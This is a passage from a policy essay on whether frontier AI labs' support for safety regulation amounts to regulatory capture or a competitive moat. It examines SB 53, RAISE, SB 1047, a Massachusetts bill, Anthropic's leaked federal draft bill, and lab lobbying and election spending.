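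The argument from exemptions has a weakness, because exempting small developers is safe only while they cannot build very dangerous models. If that changes, the safety concerns that now justify regulating the largest companies will justify regulating everyone, which could create the moat that critics fear. An entity-based law could also be very burdensome for the companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave its content open, with options ranging from simple disclosure to constant inspections like those at a nuclear power plant.

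### Compliance costs and training costs

Few companies could build a frontier model even without regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system in 2025 at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The hypothetical $5 million for compliance would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million system and 0.25% to the cost of a $2 billion one. The $5 million is an assumption, but ten times as much would still add only 10% to the cost of the cheaper system. A company that can raise $500 million for training can probably raise a little more for compliance. On this view, the moat is the cost of computing, which companies face whatever the law requires.

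Compliance may still cost challengers more than incumbents. According to the RAISE bill's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, while others were not disclosing enough. A law that requires what the leaders already do costs them little. The difference is probably small for disclosure, but it would grow if the law required expensive testing that only the leaders already did.

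A delay or a ban could matter much more than the cost of compliance. Suppose a start-up borrows $500 million at 10% interest to train a model, then waits six months for approval. The interest alone comes to $25 million, five times the assumed annual cost of compliance. By then its competitors may have released something better. If the government refuses approval, the start-up could lose the entire investment.

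Anthropic now supports rules of this kind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right approach while the risks were unclear, but that the government now needed binding powers like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four risks:

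- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could accelerate the other three

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. He would allow either a public agency or government-authorised private organisations to do the testing, and he wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

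The exemptions in SB 53 and RAISE are a weaker defence of what Anthropic wants now, because Amodei's outline has a computing threshold but no revenue exemption. It could therefore apply to a challenger before that company had earned anything. Sacks has warned that models would wait in "long queues" for testing and approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Established companies would wait in the same queue, perhaps more often because they release more models, but each wait would hurt them less. A legal deadline for each decision would reduce the problem but would not help a developer whose model failed, though blocking dangerous models is the purpose of the test.

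### Amodei's answer to the charge

Amodei defended his company at length on the social network X in August 2026, after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast. Baker said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, repeated the accusation of regulatory capture.

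Kahn reports that Amodei thought Silicon Valley libertarians tended to see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere saw it as a limit on corporate power. Amodei considered both views too simple. He wrote that Anthropic's proposals were meant to slow frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". As evidence, he said that many rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, or applied only to the most advanced models.

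He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. Open-weight models only partly solve this, he argued, since they need computing power too. He wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

The texts of SB 53 and RAISE support his description of the exemptions. But Anthropic's closest competitors are other frontier companies, so a rule that slowed all of them equally could preserve its lead. Critics would add that small firms don't threaten Anthropic until they are large enough for the rules to cover them. On the other hand, a rule that slows the leaders and exempts everyone else gives the others time to catch up, which a company seeking a moat would not want. How much the exemption helps them depends on whether a challenger can get close to the frontier before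 the rules apply to it, which it often could under a revenue threshold but probably not under a computing threshold.

A post attributed to Amodei in early December 2026 went further, saying that critics apply the concept of regulatory capture in "basically nonsensical ways". This is a fair complaint about critics who treat any support for regulation as proof of capture, but it is too strong to apply to the whole charge, since some of the labs' own researchers had raised the same concern in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

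### Motive and merit

A rule can benefit the company that asked for it and still be a good rule. Its merit depends on whether its benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of the moat, and not on its supporters' motives. Suppose that mandatory testing prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year but costs the public $2 billion through compliance expenses and weaker competition, with most of that money ending up as profit for the leading labs. The labs gain, and the public is still $8 billion better off. If the two figures were reversed, the rule would be bad even if all its supporters were sincere.

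Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants, citing a joke by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn notes that California's law has made this less true. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with food-safety rules than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it makes the risk to competition in AI look too small. A restaurant costs much less to open than a frontier lab and does not need approval for each new dish. Losing one or two potential entrants would also matter much more in AI, which has only five to ten frontier firms.

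Motive is still a reason to check the evidence. Governments depend on the labs for much of that evidence, and a company that would profit from a rule has reason to exaggerate the harm it would prevent. The remedy is to get evidence from people who do not stand to gain, such as independent testers.

The same caution applies to the accusers, and not only to Andreessen and Meta. Baker is an investor, and Sacks was a technology investor before he advised Trump. Companies that build on open-weight models would lose a cheap option if a licence kept those models off the market. In Yandle's terms, the campaign against regulation may have its own bootleggers, alongside people who sincerely worry about concentrated power. Dismissing arguments because of a financial interest would rule out almost everyone prominent in this debate.

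Some critics of the labs, including Karpf, do not oppose regulation itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. These critics object to who designs the rules, and could still favor strict ones.

### The defence tested against Stigler's theory

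Exemptions for small firms do not by themselves refute Stigler's theory. He expected small firms to have more influence in politics than in the market, as the oil import quotas that favoured small refiners showed. A Stiglerian could therefore see the exemptions in SB 53 and RAISE as a concession the largest labs made to get a law they wanted. But the oil quotas favoured refiners that already existed, whereas the AI exemptions also apply to companies not yet founded. Stigler's theory can explain lenient treatment of existing small firms more easily than it can explain why an industry would seek a barrier to entry that exempts newcomers.

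Opposition from within the industry is similarly ambiguous. A Massachusetts state senate proposal would make large AI developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. Amodei's proposals to Congress have also had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

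Stigler acknowledged that an industry does not always get its way, and a divided industry should find it even harder. If most large developers oppose a rule, it is difficult to say that the industry acquired it. The charge would then have to be that one company is using the law against the others, as in Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs. For the Massachusetts proposal, that would require evidence that independent evaluations would cost Anthropic less than they would cost Google or OpenAI, or that Anthropic would lose fewer customers because of them.

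The theory may also become impossible to disprove. If critics treat a company's support for a rule as evidence that it wants a moat, and its competitors' opposition only as evidence that the moat would work, no company's position could count against the charge. The thresholds and exemptions that companies ask for would be better evidence. A lab seeking protection from newcomers should try to lower the thresholds or remove the exemptions, while a lab that wanted only to restrain the frontier should defend them even as smaller competitors began to catch up.

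## What the labs have lobbied for

Many critics of the AI companies have the opposite worry to Sacks's, that the labs use their influence mainly to weaken or delay rules. Carpenter and Moss would call this corrosive capture. Readers can check both charges against the companies' letters, testimony and draft laws.

### What outside experts feared in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and rules that moved duties from a model's developers to the businesses that use it.

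Only three of them discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those three doubted that the companies were seeking a moat. One thought a moat was not yet a goal because AI developers had not yet turned their products into a successful business. That reason no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public by mid-2026. The other thought legal barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, and that argument still holds.

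A former congressional staffer described a milder strategy, in which large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits this description fairly well. Anthropic pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety policies of the kind the law would require. But it also praised the exemptions for start-ups, which left other large developers as the competitors who would have to catch up.

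Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting means shaping which problems and remedies officials consider. For instance, a company might argue that regulation would let China win, or publish a voluntary safety policy that later becomes the template for a law.

Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warned that calling it captured while the debate continued could be premature. The sample was small, and the researchers found people partly through their own contacts and approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. No government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules for such systems. The counts therefore reflect what worried a group of outsiders early in the debate, and cannot show how often companies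 did any of these things.

### Evidence in public comments

If companies were using their technical knowledge to steer regulators, evidence of it might appear in the written comments that American agencies invite before making rules. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal notices about AI and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

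Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. 38 commenters made 55% of all the citations to their own organisation's material, and they included universities and civil society groups as well as firms.

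These results count against the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical evidence, at least through public comments. They are much weaker evidence about industry's influence. The business category includes every kind of firm that commented. Many of the notices have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment changed one. A company whose executives can meet officials privately may not need to cite evidence in its comments. Trade associations, which often speak for these firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did.

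Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies' safety research, such as evaluations and alignment techniques, can also steer regulators away from binding rules and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This could well happen, particularly when a government has little expertise of its own. But an evaluation can also reveal a danger that persuades lawmakers to act, and a company that cared only about safety would publish evaluations too. Showing corrosive capture would require a case in which officials were ready to adopt a binding rule but dropped it because of the voluntary alternative.

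### Opposition to binding rules, 2022 to 2025

Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. OpenAI argued in a September 2022 paper to European officials that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. A high-risk label would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

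OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed. Eight months later, Altman asked for licences for more powerful models. His request did not strictly contradict OpenAI's earlier position, but the company had opposed a burden on the product it was selling and then supported one that would fall mainly on future products.

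Other companies also tried to narrow the Act. Experts told Wei and colleagues about attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for the most advanced ones. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. All of these changes would have helped newcomers at least as much as established firms, whereas a moat has to put newcomers at a disadvantage.

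California's SB 1047 divided the labs in 2024. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have allowed the state to sue developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that rules on frontier safety should come from the federal government. Anthropic declined to support the original version and asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted many of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

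OpenAI, Google and Meta's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the moat theory. A company seeking an entry barrier might have preferred a lower threshold, but it would hardly have fought the whole bill. Anthropic's role is more ambiguous. Its amendments weakened the bill, as the theory of corrosive capture would predict, but they also made it easier for Anthropic to support a bill that its largest competitors wanted to defeat.

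By 2025 OpenAI's public position had changed. In March it asked the White House to exempt AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. On 8 May Altman testified to the Senate again. Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's wording invited that answer, and opposing a heavy-handed system does not mean opposing every test before release. But two years earlier Altman had volunteered the idea of a licensing agency. If OpenAI had wanted licences as a moat in 2023, it had apparently dropped the idea by 2025, when it had more to protect.

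Preemption became a dominant subject of AI lobbying that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Republicans considered blocking state AI rules through their tax and spending law, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Companies facing several state laws have an innocent reason to want preemption, because one national standard is cheaper to follow than fifty. Preemption becomes corrosive when it replaces state laws with a weaker federal rule or with none.

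### The Massachusetts bill

Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed in 2026, when Massachusetts considered requiring regular independent evaluations of large developers. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations said the state senate's version "raises the bar on AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project also supported it. OpenAI wrote to lawmakers to object to the AI provisions and recommend a requirement like one in an Illinois bill.

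OpenAI was therefore asking for a different rule rather than no rule. That makes its letters weaker evidence of corrosive capture than its opposition to SB 1047, though a company can also weaken a bill by offering a milder substitute. The coalition behind the senate's version was of the kind Yandle described, in which a company with commercial interests joined campaigners who had none. The coalition ended once Anthropic's own federal bill became public.

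### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic also published a detailed framework for such a law, which added a financial threshold to the computing threshold outlined in Amodei's essay (Anthropic, 2026). The law would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with no revenue would be exempt until its research budget passed $1 billion, which partly answers the objection that Amodei's plan could cover challengers before they had any revenue.

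This framework would let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said it represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). However, the power to block models was much narrower in the draft than in the framework.

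The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

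Independent evaluators would register with the department and examine the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports and protect whistleblowers. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the draft. New York's RAISE Act, which the draft would override, allows 72 hours.

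Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group had criticized an earlier version of their bill for doing too little. Yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft to be much weaker.

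The FRONTIER Act set requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome checks. This is a familiar danger when a company chooses and pays its own inspector.

Another was the court procedure, under which the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, noted that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

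Both bills would preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving child-safety laws in place. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a dangerous model would probably be harder to block under Anthropic's bill than under existing law. Hashim did think its provisions on the security of AI companies, models escaping control and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

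Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had put its framework into legislative language because officials had asked to see it, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to rewrite the preemption section so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure labs could shut their models down. He defended a demanding test in court as protection against abuse of the blocking power, but agreed that the test must not be so strict that nobody could use the power.

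Cimino also said that the thresholds for death and damage came directly from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. That precedent supports the thresholds better than the rest of the test. Anthropic's framework, following state law, had defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", but the draft let the government block a model only if the risk was imminent. Imminence is much harder to prove for a technology whose dangers may appear only after release.

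Mowshowitz disagreed, because he thought some AI accidents could be irreversible and the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. But Anthropic had reason to fear abuse. It was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Mowshowitz described the government's earlier action against its Fable 5 model as terrible and ad hoc. Hashim, too, thought the company had written the draft to protect itself from a capricious administration.

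In the Chinese commentary, 陈 saw a moat in the same text, arguing that established companies could adapt to the rules most cheaply while latecomers would face high compliance costs. But the framework's thresholds would cover only about five companies, and the features that angered safety advocates would lower the cost of complying. A challenger could also hire an undemanding evaluator and would be hard to block. The draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit the government's power over frontier labs, including itself, than that it wanted to keep newcomers out.

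Even so, the draft is at most evidence of attempted corrosive capture, because Carpenter and Moss require an actual shift in policy and Congress had not adopted any of the draft. The comparison also depends on what would otherwise have become law. The draft looks weak next to the FRONTIER Act, but if Congress would pass nothing stronger, the draft's evaluations might add something that the state laws lack.

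### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the first. Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, while the chipmaker Nvidia spent $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reported that spending by AI companies jumped again in the third quarter as the prospect of regulation grew. The labs still spent less than the largest technology companies. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

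Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates who favour lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported both sums. Brockman's support for lighter regulation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole industry wants regulation as a moat.

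Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reported a total of more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterm elections. That figure combines money from people with opposing goals, as do lobbying totals. Bloomberg Government's analysis of AI lobbying found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, spent more than $1 million on lobbyists in 2025.

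Some of the labs' own lobbying money also goes to issues other than safety rules. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists discussed its Pentagon dispute, export controls and energy infrastructure, while OpenAI's discussed copyright and cloud computing, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Money spent on getting a permit for a power line, for example, is not evidence of capture under either theory.

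Spending is also a poor measure of influence. A company may spend heavily and lose, or get its way because officials need its expertise. Lobbying totals would miss episodes like one in 2026, when three leading senators were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI and disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report that Newsquawk relayed.

Intent is even harder to establish, because American lobbying disclosures list the subjects and bills a company raised with officials, but not which side it took or what wording it proposed. The public learned what Anthropic had proposed to Congress in October only because someone leaked the draft.
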